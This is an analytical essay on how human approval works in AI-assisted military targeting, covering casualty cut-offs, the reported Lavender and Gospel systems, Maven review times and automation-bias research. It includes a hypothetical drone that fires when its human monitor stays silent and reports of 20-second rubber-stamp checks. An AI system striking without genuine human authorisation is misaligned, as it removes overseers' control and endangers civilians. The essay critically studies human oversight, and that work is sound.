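| Engagement authority | May this commander approve this attack? | Whether the commander should |

None of these findings settles proportionality, which the commander still has to judge.

The collateral damage estimate also cannot expose a mistaken identification, because analysts count the people near the target but not the target himself. If an algorithm has labelled a farmer as a fighter and he is driving alone on an empty road, the estimate is zero civilian deaths. A low estimate usually allows a more junior commander to approve the strike, so the mistake can also mean that someone less senior reviews his file.

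A lawful attack may still be unwise. British commanders have a legal adviser, who tells them whether the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack, and a separate policy adviser, who tells them whether they should make it, given the government's aims and the likely political damage. This separation makes it harder for a commander to treat legal clearance as a recommendation to strike. Both advisers still depend on the target folder for their facts.

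### Moving the decision up or down

Under US doctrine, a decision goes to a more senior commander mainly when the expected harm to civilians is high or the target is politically sensitive. The American method for estimating that harm, which NATO borrows, has five levels of analysis, and staff stop at the first level that shows the risk to be low. They forecast a number of deaths only at the fifth level.

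For years, US commanders compared the number of civilian deaths expected from a strike with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the highest number that a commander at a given level could accept without asking a superior. US forces reportedly used a cut-off of thirty during the Iraq war. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off varied with the type of target and the density of the surrounding area. A cut-off of zero meant that any expected civilian death required senior approval. The Pentagon had removed the cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, though the idea still influences how allied forces work.

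Suppose a regional commander may approve strikes with up to three expected civilian deaths. Staff estimate that dropping a large bomb on a workshop at noon would kill six civilians, so the request has to go to the commander's superior. Using a smaller bomb at night lowers the estimate to two, and the regional commander can approve the strike. Staff avoided the referral by taking precautions, but they could also have avoided it by assuming, on thin evidence, that the neighbours would be away.

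Governments can also move authority down the chain of command by changing the rules, as the Trump administration did for Somalia in 2017. In February 2025, according to CBS News, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased White House oversight of air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. The new policy gave commanders more freedom to authorise such attacks and widened the range of people they could target. Commanders closer to an operation may know more about it and can act faster, but fewer people outside the operation can then refuse it.

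A change reported in 2026 may alter what humans contribute to targeting. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The doctrine reportedly refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will supervise strikes that software begins. The phrase alone does not establish that, because "actions" might include pointing a camera as well as firing a missile.

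If the phrase does cover attacks, much depends on what happens when the person monitoring the system says nothing. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, imagines such a case in an article for the Modern War Institute. A drone requests permission to hit a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, one second before the opportunity closes, and six noncombatants die. Nobody approved that strike, but somebody must earlier have approved a system that treats a lack of response as approval.

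### Strikes, lists and rules

Most people think of approval as approval of a single strike. The commander knows which target the crew will attack, roughly when, with what weapon and with what expected harm to civilians. This information may be wrong, but it concerns a particular place and time, and new evidence about that place can change the commander's decision.

A commander who approves a list knows the targets but does not yet know many of the circumstances. A man may be on the list because he leads a rocket unit, but the commander does not know whether the crew will find him at a launch site or at his sister's wedding. Someone therefore has to consider the circumstances later.

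An approver can also permit a rule, such as "treat everyone who scores above this threshold as a fighter" or "accept up to this many civilian deaths for a target of this rank". The approver then doesn't know who the individual targets will be. Choosing the threshold means choosing an error rate, even if nobody states it, because a lower threshold flags more fighters and more civilians. The people who apply the rule may feel they are only carrying out policy, and those who set it may feel they never decided to kill anyone in particular.

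Advance approval of a rule can be reasonable. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. In its fully autonomous mode, the software decides whether an object is a threat by applying criteria that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, and nobody approves individual shots. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites the view that those engineers have in effect made the targeting decision. The arrangement works because a falling mortar shell looks much the same every time and is never a civilian. But a rule for identifying members of an armed group has to distinguish people who fight from people who don't, even though their phone use, friends and movements may look alike.

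### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known reports of approval by rule come from Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, described a system called Lavender to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. On their account, the process after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 ran as follows:

1. **Rating.** Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
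2. **List.** People above a threshold became potential targets. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 men.
3. **Check.** An officer looked at each name. One described spending about 20 seconds on a target, and the main purpose was to confirm that the person was male.
4. **Location alert.** A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked listed men and signalled when they entered their family homes.
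5. **Bomb.** Aircraft struck the house. For junior members, crews typically used unguided bombs, because officers did not want to spend scarce precision weapons on them.

According to the officers, the army gave Lavender sweeping approval about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right in about 90 percent of cases. Before the war, officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser then signed off.

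If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 men who did not belong there. If the sample had 400 names, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 men. Whoever accepted the result approved an error of about that size without knowing which names were wrong. The test also would not have covered a later list drawn up with a lower threshold.

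Two of the officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and that it several times authorised more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The New York Times later reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which moved the decision down the chain of command and set a high limit on it.

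According to these reports, most of the substantive decisions were made as general policy, namely the threshold, the casualty limit, the choice to strike at home and the type of bomb. Only the check and the final permission to attack concerned a particular man. Checking that the target was male could catch some errors of identity, such as a phone that had passed from a husband to his wife, but could not show whether a man was a fighter, a policeman or someone who shared a fighter's name. The officer who described the 20-second check said he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. Another defended the practice, arguing that in wartime nobody has time to examine every junior militant and that the software's margin of error was worth accepting.

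The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it does not contain a list of people whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. In Israeli descriptions of the wider process, these tools are used only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, before corroboration and review by legal advisers.

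The accounts may differ partly because one describes written orders and the other describes practice. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure for more targets spend 20 seconds on it. On other points the accounts contradict each other, particularly on whether the output worked as a list of people to kill. The public evidence consists of anonymous testimony on one side and official statements on the other. Records of how long each review took, what reviewers opened and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

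The Gospel, or Habsora, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. A human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until early 2023, said that in the war of May 2021 the system produced 100 targets a day and that forces attacked half of them. Forces may have left the other half alone because commanders were selective, or only because aircraft were busy elsewhere.

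In a description that DiNapoli quotes in translation, the military gives the Gospel's goal as a "full match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification by humans. Agreement is evidence that both are right if the analyst identifies the target before seeing the recommendation, but otherwise a high rate of agreement may mean only that analysts defer to the machine. An American review of the 2021 war found that the system had data on what was a target but little on what was not. Staff had discarded the material that analysts examined and rejected, so the software could not learn from those rejections.

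### Casualty cut-offs

A limit such as 15 or 20 deaths makes approval quicker, because staff can compare two numbers. Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, treats such limits as part of a longer trend in which armed forces turn legal and ethical judgements into numbers. She argues that decision-support software, by adding speed and scale, could reduce the proportionality assessment to arithmetic and replace the reasoning that the law requires of a commander.

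Proportionality depends on what the particular attack is expected to achieve. A strike expected to kill four civilians may be proportionate if it would stop a crew about to fire rockets at a town, but plainly is not if it would kill a guard at an empty depot. Both strikes fall on the same side of any fixed limit on civilian deaths, so lawyers instead judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available.

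A limit on expected deaths can also influence the judgement it was not meant to affect. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A commander with a limit of 20 may regard a forecast of 12 as moderate, although 12 deaths would have seemed shocking without the limit. The limit also undermines the duty of precaution, because staff have less reason to look for a way to reduce 12 deaths to three once 12 is acceptable.

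Defenders of cut-offs reply that the number was meant to make a commander stop and ask someone more senior, not to define lawful harm. Without it, each commander would decide alone how much harm was too much, often under fire and with comrades calling for help. A limit that the commander cannot waive protects civilians from the effects of that pressure, and a cut-off of zero comes close to a ban. A fixed rule also makes violations easier to prove. It is far easier to show that a commander approved a strike with an estimate of eight under a limit of five than to show that the commander weighed the harm badly.

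Both sides can be right, because the same figure can serve two purposes. It can trigger a senior review, which adds a judgement, or it can serve as an allowance that officers apply instead of making one. The reported Israeli limits seem to have worked as allowances, though the testimony does not show how often commanders refused a strike that fell within them. The level of the limit matters as much as its purpose, because a limit of 20 does very little to restrain a mid-ranking officer who can approve strikes within it.

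Cut-offs also apply to each strike separately. If a commander may accept up to five civilian deaths per strike, fifty strikes with an estimate of three each would be expected to kill 150 civilians, and no superior would have approved any of the strikes. To control the total, a senior commander would also have to set a limit for the whole campaign.

### What the final signature decides

Critics of divided targeting often describe the last approval as a formality. Set out in full, their argument runs:

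1. An approval is a decision only if the approver can assess the grounds for the strike.
2. By the time a file reaches the approver, other people and their software have settled the grounds.
3. The approver has no practical means of reopening them.
4. The signature therefore only ratifies what others have decided.

The critics' conclusion depends on the third step, which they tend to leave unstated. Even if analysts settled on an interpretation weeks ago, the commander can still ask for the original recording, send a drone for another look or refuse approval. Whether the commander can use those options in practice depends on the headquarters, the workload and the time available.

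The opening premise asks too much if "assess" means personally checking the evidence. A surgeon who removes a tumour relying on a pathologist's report has still decided to operate. This reliance is reasonable when the surgeon has reason to think the pathologist is competent, knows how uncertain the diagnosis is and can ask questions. The commander in the F-16 example relied on intelligence staff in the same way. On this view, an approver needs to assess the people and methods behind a finding but need not repeat their work.

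That defence is harder to apply to software. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says that conventional planning has built-in checks, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI arrives at a plan. An analyst can say "I was never sure about the second phone", but software that outputs a score of 87 gives no sign of doubt unless its designers have built in a way to express it.

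How a probability is presented also matters. Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to the equivalent one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

People can also have grounds to trust a system without understanding its inner workings. DiNapoli notes that Johannes Kepler understood the motion of the planets from observation, decades before Isaac Newton explained it. People can likewise come to know a system through extensive testing. A commander may then have better evidence about a well-tested classifier than about a newly arrived analyst, provided that the tests resembled the conditions in which the unit is using it.

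The claim that others have already settled the grounds is also only partly true, because some facts, such as who is in the house that night, do not exist until shortly before the attack. An Israeli military source told the Guardian that an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain in a building and shows the result as green, yellow or red. The person who approves the strike could contribute to the decision by asking what yellow means, how old the data are and whether anyone has seen children. If a green result is enough to proceed, the designers who set the boundaries between the colours have made much of that decision too.

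DiNapoli gives a different reply. He accepts that the last person may contribute little, but argues that people control a system in three ways: by designing and testing it, by taking part in its operation and by overseeing its results, so less involvement in one requires more in the others. He compares the person in charge to a conductor, who can keep the orchestra together without playing every instrument. His argument extends to software the view that Ekelhof called distributed control.

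The comparison with a conductor is useful, but a conductor hears a wrong note at once, while a commander may not learn for months, if ever, that a strike killed the wrong family, because evidence from the ground is often poor. Control through oversight depends on feedback about such errors, which designers and supervisors need to correct the system. DiNapoli notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross is uncertain whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target.

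The argument therefore holds for only some approvals. An approval is a real decision if the approver has information that could lead them to refuse, and can refuse without having to justify the refusal as if it were an obstruction. A commander who questions the staff and sees their disagreements meets this standard. The reported 20-second check does not, because almost nothing the officer looked at helped show whether the man was a fighter.

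### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats have tried to turn this intuition into a standard. The term "meaningful human control" first appeared in 2013 in a report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. The report named three elements: those planning an attack must have adequate information about its context, a person must start the attack with a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

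States have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four later proposals, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Proposal | What people must know | Must they be able to intervene? | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area | Yes, by quickly suspending or aborting the attack | Active thought and enough time to deliberate |
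| CNAS, 2015 | Enough about target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful | No | Conscious decisions, a tested weapon, trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context | Yes, in time | Predictable and transparent technology; accountability |
| ICRC, 2017 | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Yes, under human supervision | Predictability; limits on tasks, targets, place and time |

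DiNapoli thinks a general duty to allow intervention goes too far, since at least 30 countries already use defensive systems that may act too fast for anyone to stop an individual shot. He proposes a simpler test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person keeps the ability "to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. An operator who only presses a button by reflex would not meet this test.

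Whether the reported use of Lavender meets the standard depends on the definition. It fails ICRAC's test, which requires time to deliberate on the nature of the target, and probably the CNAS test, which requires enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful. The answer is less clear under DiNapoli's version. The officers making the checks had very little influence on the outcomes, but those who set the threshold and the casualty limits had a great deal, and they knew the approximate error rate. A military can have firm control over a process that kills many civilians. The standard can help to establish that people chose a result, but the law of armed conflict determines whether they were entitled to choose it.

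Trabucco doubts that Article 36's original elements add much. She argues that the law already requires attackers to gather information, and that requiring a human action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She also argues that accountability comes after the attack and does not change how the machine behaves. This last point is incomplete, because people who expect to answer for a system have a reason to test it and restrict its use beforehand. She is more convincing when she asks what control means at each stage, from design through operational planning to the attack itself. For example, a planner who keeps an autonomous weapon out of cities may protect more civilians than an operator watching a screen.

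David Deptula, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it, and that commanders and operators must retain appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This distinction separates a system that recommends a target from one that launches a missile by itself. It is less useful for judging recommendations because, on either side's account, Lavender supported people who approved the attacks. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that even with tight guardrails, technology can drive human decisions when people and machines work at different speeds.

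### The reach of Directive 3000.09

Deptula's wording echoes US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Britain's equivalent is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

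The directive requires developers to test a weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

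The directive also leaves out most of the software in the targeting cycle, because it covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli illustrates the gap with three programs that the US Army tested together in 2020. TITAN gathered data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Together they covered much of the path from raw data to a proposed attack, but the directive governs none of them because none is a weapon. Many such tools are also excluded from the legal reviews that states conduct for new weapons. No published policy of this kind would cover a US equivalent of the Gospel unless the military built it into a weapon.

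Other law still applies to the people who use these tools. CNN reports that this law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. The person who signs an approval is therefore legally responsible, but the software that helped shape the target file may not have passed a comparable review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned that shorter testing and weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

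Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law and add requirements to it. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let an operator supervise them, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. If Congress applied the record-keeping rule to software that only nominates targets, an approver could check why a name was on the list before signing.

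## How much time review gets

A record of why a name is on the list helps an approver only if there is time to read it. Public debate about that time often confuses the time from detection to strike, the total staff time spent on the target, and the time the approver spends on the file. Suppose analysts spot an arms depot, and aircraft bomb it ten days later. Twelve staff spend five hours each on the target, and the commander considers the file for four minutes before approving the strike.

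| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Elapsed time | Time from detection to strike | 10 days |
| Staff time | Hours that everyone spends on the target, added together | 60 hours |
| Approver's time | Time the approver spends considering the file | 4 minutes |

Elapsed time, staff time and the commander's time can each change independently. Clearer weather might bring the strike forward by a week without anyone reading faster. Software that retrieves old images in a second might cut staff time to 20 hours but leave the commander's four minutes unchanged. A long elapsed time doesn't show that the review was careful, because a folder can sit unopened for most of it.

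Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, mixed up staff time and elapsed time when he told The Innovator that AI was reducing tens of thousands of hours of human work to seconds and minutes. A thousand people working for the same minute put in almost 17 hours between them, so a very fast process can still involve a good deal of human work.

Armed forces wanted to shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it long before they had this software. In 2000 the head of US Air Combat Command set a goal of destroying newly found targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, reported in 2024 that a "target pass" in US Army exercises with Maven now took less than a minute. That appears to be the time a target takes to pass through the system,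 and it does not measure how long anyone spent considering the target. Figures for how long the approver spends are much rarer. The best known is the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported for Lavender. The three-minute figure in Airwars' story is fictional.

### Maven's 20 people and 1,000 decisions

A simple formula gives the average staff time available for each decision:

**staff time per decision = reviewers × hours worked ÷ decisions**

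Two widely repeated figures for Maven are relevant to review time: a team of 20 doing the work of 2,000, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

| Arrangement, at 1,000 decisions an hour | Time per decision |
|---|---:|
| One person decides everything in sequence | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 people share the load, one to a decision | 72 seconds |
| 20 people share the load, three to a decision | 24 seconds for each checker |
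| 2,000 people share the load | 2 hours of staff time |

The first row divides the 3,600 seconds in an hour by 1,000 decisions, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds, or 72 for each decision, and three checkers would have to split that time. The last row shows that if output stays the same while the staff shrinks to a hundredth of its size, human time per decision also falls to a hundredth. The five-second minimum proposed in ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would rule out only the first arrangement.

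Both figures originate in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its researchers interviewed members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

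Probasco left out operational details of a system still in use, so the comparison includes no target count or error rate. Matching the older cell's performance on a firing range is also weak evidence that 20 people could protect civilians as well as 2,000 did. But many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days collecting and passing on data, and software could replace most of those people without reducing the time available for judgement.

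Probasco described 1,000 decisions an hour as army leaders' goal for "firing units", not as a result they had achieved, and did not link the number to the cell of 20. The figure of 72 seconds of staff time per decision therefore applies only if one such cell made all the decisions. Ten cells would have 12 minutes of staff time for each. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a different wording of the goal, in which the system and its soldiers help "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Readers could easily take that to mean one officer approving a strike every 3.6 seconds.

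Probasco also defined a decision as "choosing and dismissing targets", so ruling out a tractor at a glance counts as much as nominating a house. That makes the average a poor guide to how long a serious candidate gets. Suppose the 20 people dismiss 900 candidates in ten seconds each. That takes 9,000 of their 72,000 seconds and leaves 63,000 for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes each. The average is still 72 seconds, the same as if they had spent 72 seconds on every candidate.

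Later versions dropped these qualifications. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), another CSET paper, shortened the finding to "20 do the work of 2,000". The website Vision of Humanity combined the goal with a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran. Cooper wrote on X on 11 March 2026 that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". The website took this as apparent confirmation that the military had reached one decision every 3.6 seconds.

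Cooper's statement does not support that reading. He gave no number of decisions and did not say which processes he meant. Cutting the search for every recent image of a building to five seconds would give reviewers more time, but cutting the review itself to five seconds would give them less. His assurance that humans will always make the final decision is compatible with both cases, because it sets no minimum time for that decision.

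### Strike rates in the Iran war

The pace of the Iran campaign seemed to confirm the worry that reviewers would get only seconds per target. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called that ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures relayed by Vision of Humanity. On a panel published as CFR's *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the 13,000 strikes took place within about 38 days.

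At 1,000 strikes a day, there is a strike every 86 seconds on average. Over the 38 days, the average was 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Feldstein calculated that the opening rate left roughly seventy seconds for each decision if staff worked through the targets one after another. His arithmetic is slightly off, but the assumption matters more, because staff can review many targets at once and can do so long before the war begins.

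The interval between strikes measures how fast a force can deliver weapons. It equals the review time per target only if people review targets one at a time, each just before it is attacked. If 200 analysts had spent a hundred eight-hour days preparing the first day's 1,000 targets, each target would have received 160 hours of staff time, and aircraft and missiles could still have hit one every 86 seconds. The strike rate would have been the same if the analysts had spent ten minutes on each target's folder three years earlier.

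Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the same panel that staff would normally draw deliberate targets from a standing "target deck". The air component commander, for instance, relies on professionals to explain why a target is on the list, so approval may take only a very brief conversation. The most sensitive targets can go as high as the secretary of defense or the White House for approval. A commander who approved 1,000 targets one by one in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each, but commanders could also approve targets in batches over the preceding months.

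Early preparation creates a different problem, because the facts can change before the attack. Shanahan, who stressed how few facts he had, suspected that the school in Minab was on an old list as a Revolutionary Guard site and that people had missed the change. Staff may spend many hours on such a target and still need a few more minutes to recheck it on the morning of the attack. Feldstein asked whether anyone had the time or inclination to question how old the information was.

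Strike rates become a better guide to review as a campaign goes on and the prepared targets run out. Shanahan said that in every US conflict, the calls for more targets begin after about two weeks. If half of the 13,000 Iranian targets were new, staff would have had to develop about 171 a day. A thousand people working ten hours a day could give each target 58 hours of staff time, whereas 50 people could give it less than three. The staff time available for each target therefore can't be worked out from the number of strikes without knowing the size of the staff and the share of new targets.

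For dynamic targets, elapsed time does limit how long each person can review a nomination. Shanahan said that the process from nomination to a commander's decision could take "single-digit minutes". If it takes five minutes, ten people might contribute 50 minutes between them, but none of them can review the nomination for more than five. There is also no time to wait for a drone to come back for a second look.

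### What short review does to judgement

Whether five minutes is enough depends on the evidence, the person reviewing it and the way the software presents its advice. Researchers have tested how people use advice from machines when they must decide quickly or under uncertainty, but no experiment has settled how long a commander needs to review a target folder.

The study that most resembles work in a targeting cell is Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people chose which friendly units should attack which enemy units, using automated aids that either organised the information or recommended a choice. The aids were right in either 80 or 60 percent of cases. Reliable aids made people faster. When the more reliable aids were wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised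 information did. With the less reliable aids, both kinds reduced accuracy. The sample was very small, but the pattern suggests that a mostly accurate list of proposed targets could be harder to correct than a well-arranged display of evidence.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied a task closer to the decision to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people played drone operators. They saw a quick series of images, then judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their performance fell substantially.

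Deferring to random advice can make a reviewer much less accurate. If a reviewer's first judgement is right 70 percent of the time and the reviewer gives way in 60 percent of disagreements, whether right or wrong, the final answer in those disagreements is right 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. That total includes 28 percent where the reviewer kept a correct judgement and 18 percent where the reviewer abandoned a wrong one. An army would not knowingly buy a random adviser, and deferring to a good one can raise accuracy, but the experiment is evidence that people struggle to tell the two apart.

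Experience with AI affects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's advice, but more experience does not steadily reduce it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the official who presented Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst and others with advice from an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. People also used the advice differently when the task was harder or the adviser was described as highly competent.

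These were members of the public, so the curve may look different for trained officers, but it is still relevant to a system that spreads quickly. CSIS reports Palantir's claim that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If few people stop using it, about half of its users at any time have had it for less than six months. Many of these newer users will have used other AI tools, but they will have had little opportunity to learn where Maven goes wrong.

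*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) tested the effect of time pressure. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage, alone or with an automated aid. Having less time worsened performance when they worked alone or saw the aid's advice first, but did no measurable harm when they inspected the image before seeing the advice. An analyst who identifies a building before seeing the software's label may therefore cope better with a short review than one who starts from the label.

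In the same study, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone, because participants did not make the best use of reliable advice. This complicates the case for more human intervention. Extra review time helps only if the reviewer adds something, such as evidence that the software lacks.

Cockpit research shows that people often miss such evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the events that the aid would have missed, compared with 59 percent for those with the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed it was wrong, so giving them more information would not have been enough.

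Adding a second person may not help either. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid had missed. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but did not help them notice what the aid had overlooked. So three checkers with 24 seconds each may be no better than one with 72, particularly if all three see the same screen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where telling participants that they would have to account for either their overall performance or their accuracy reduced automation bias.

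Officers in a headquarters have more training than students at a simulator, but they also have more fatigue, fear and rank to contend with. The experiments therefore do not show how many targets a hurried staff gets wrong, but they give good reason to doubt that a person's presence, by itself, is an effective check. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise the same concern about targeting software, whose recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure.

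### Whether the saved time goes into judgement

Officers who built these systems answer that software reduces drudgery and leaves more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in a 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee on 14 May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven's tools amplify human judgement. At a presentation two months earlier, he had recalled that people used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Someone could miscopy a coordinate at each transfer, so removing that step could make targeting more accurate as well as faster.

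An example based on Cukor's percentages shows where the time might go. Suppose a target used to take 100 hours of staff time, 97 for gathering data and three for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to seven hours.

| What the command does with the saving | Targets per 100 staff hours | Analysis per target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the software | 1 | 3 hours |
| Keeps the number of targets the same | 1 | 93 hours |
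| Strikes as many targets as it can with no less analysis | 10 | 3 hours |
| Demands still more targets | 12 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The software performs equally well in the last three rows, which differ only in how many targets commanders decide they want. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and the table shows how that could be true. But CSIS cites the tenfold rise in strikes and the cell of 20 as evidence, and these measure output, which would look just as impressive if less analysis had been done.

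Shanahan used to say all the time that he would love analysts and weapons specialists to have "a little bit more time back in their lives" to review targets. He still wanted this, but pressure to "do more" had grown so intense that he was no longer sure commanders would allow it, and he now worried about rubber-stamping. His doubt carries weight because he helped to build the programme and still expects AI to catch mistakes that people miss. He also questioned whether 1,000 targets a day served any purpose if hitting the right ten would achieve the war's aim.

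Witnesses raised similar doubts in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses: Feldstein, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to guarantee control of decisions made with AI.

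That warning agrees with the experiments, but the panel included no serving official who could say how long reviewers get. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for talks at the United Nations, had listed three decisions into which militaries are bringing AI: the choice of target, the kind of force and the judgement about likely civilian casualties. An official asked about review time would need to give a separate figure for each, because time spent choosing a weapon does not help identify the person targeted.

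Even members of Congress who oversee the military lack such figures. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes their uncertainty about AI's role in the Iran war. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told the outlet he was confident there was a human in the loop. He may well be right, but that person may still have had only seconds for the review.

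In June, Ansari (2026), a Democratic member of the House, drafted an amendment that would require a report to Congress on the AI tools' accuracy, including false positives and false negatives, and on whether any tool selected targets or authorised attacks without a person's direct confirmation. The report would help to establish how good the software is, but it would not show whether the people confirming the software's output had used the time it saved to look for errors.

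Maven's logs could supply some of the missing data if they record when a reviewer opens a file, which images and reports they look at and when they decide. A command could then compare the minutes of analysis per target before and after it adopted the software, separately for deliberate and dynamic targets. If analysis time had risen while the number of targets stayed level, the military reply would have strong support. A fall would not prove that judgement had got worse, because a better display can let a reviewer do an hour's work in ten minutes.

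To find out at what pace reviewers stop catching mistakes, the command could add files with known errors, such as a school marked as a barracks, to exercises and count how many reviewers reject them at different speeds. Shanahan wants after-action reviews to compare people working alone, machines working alone and the two together. The planted errors would add a check on the reviewers themselves.

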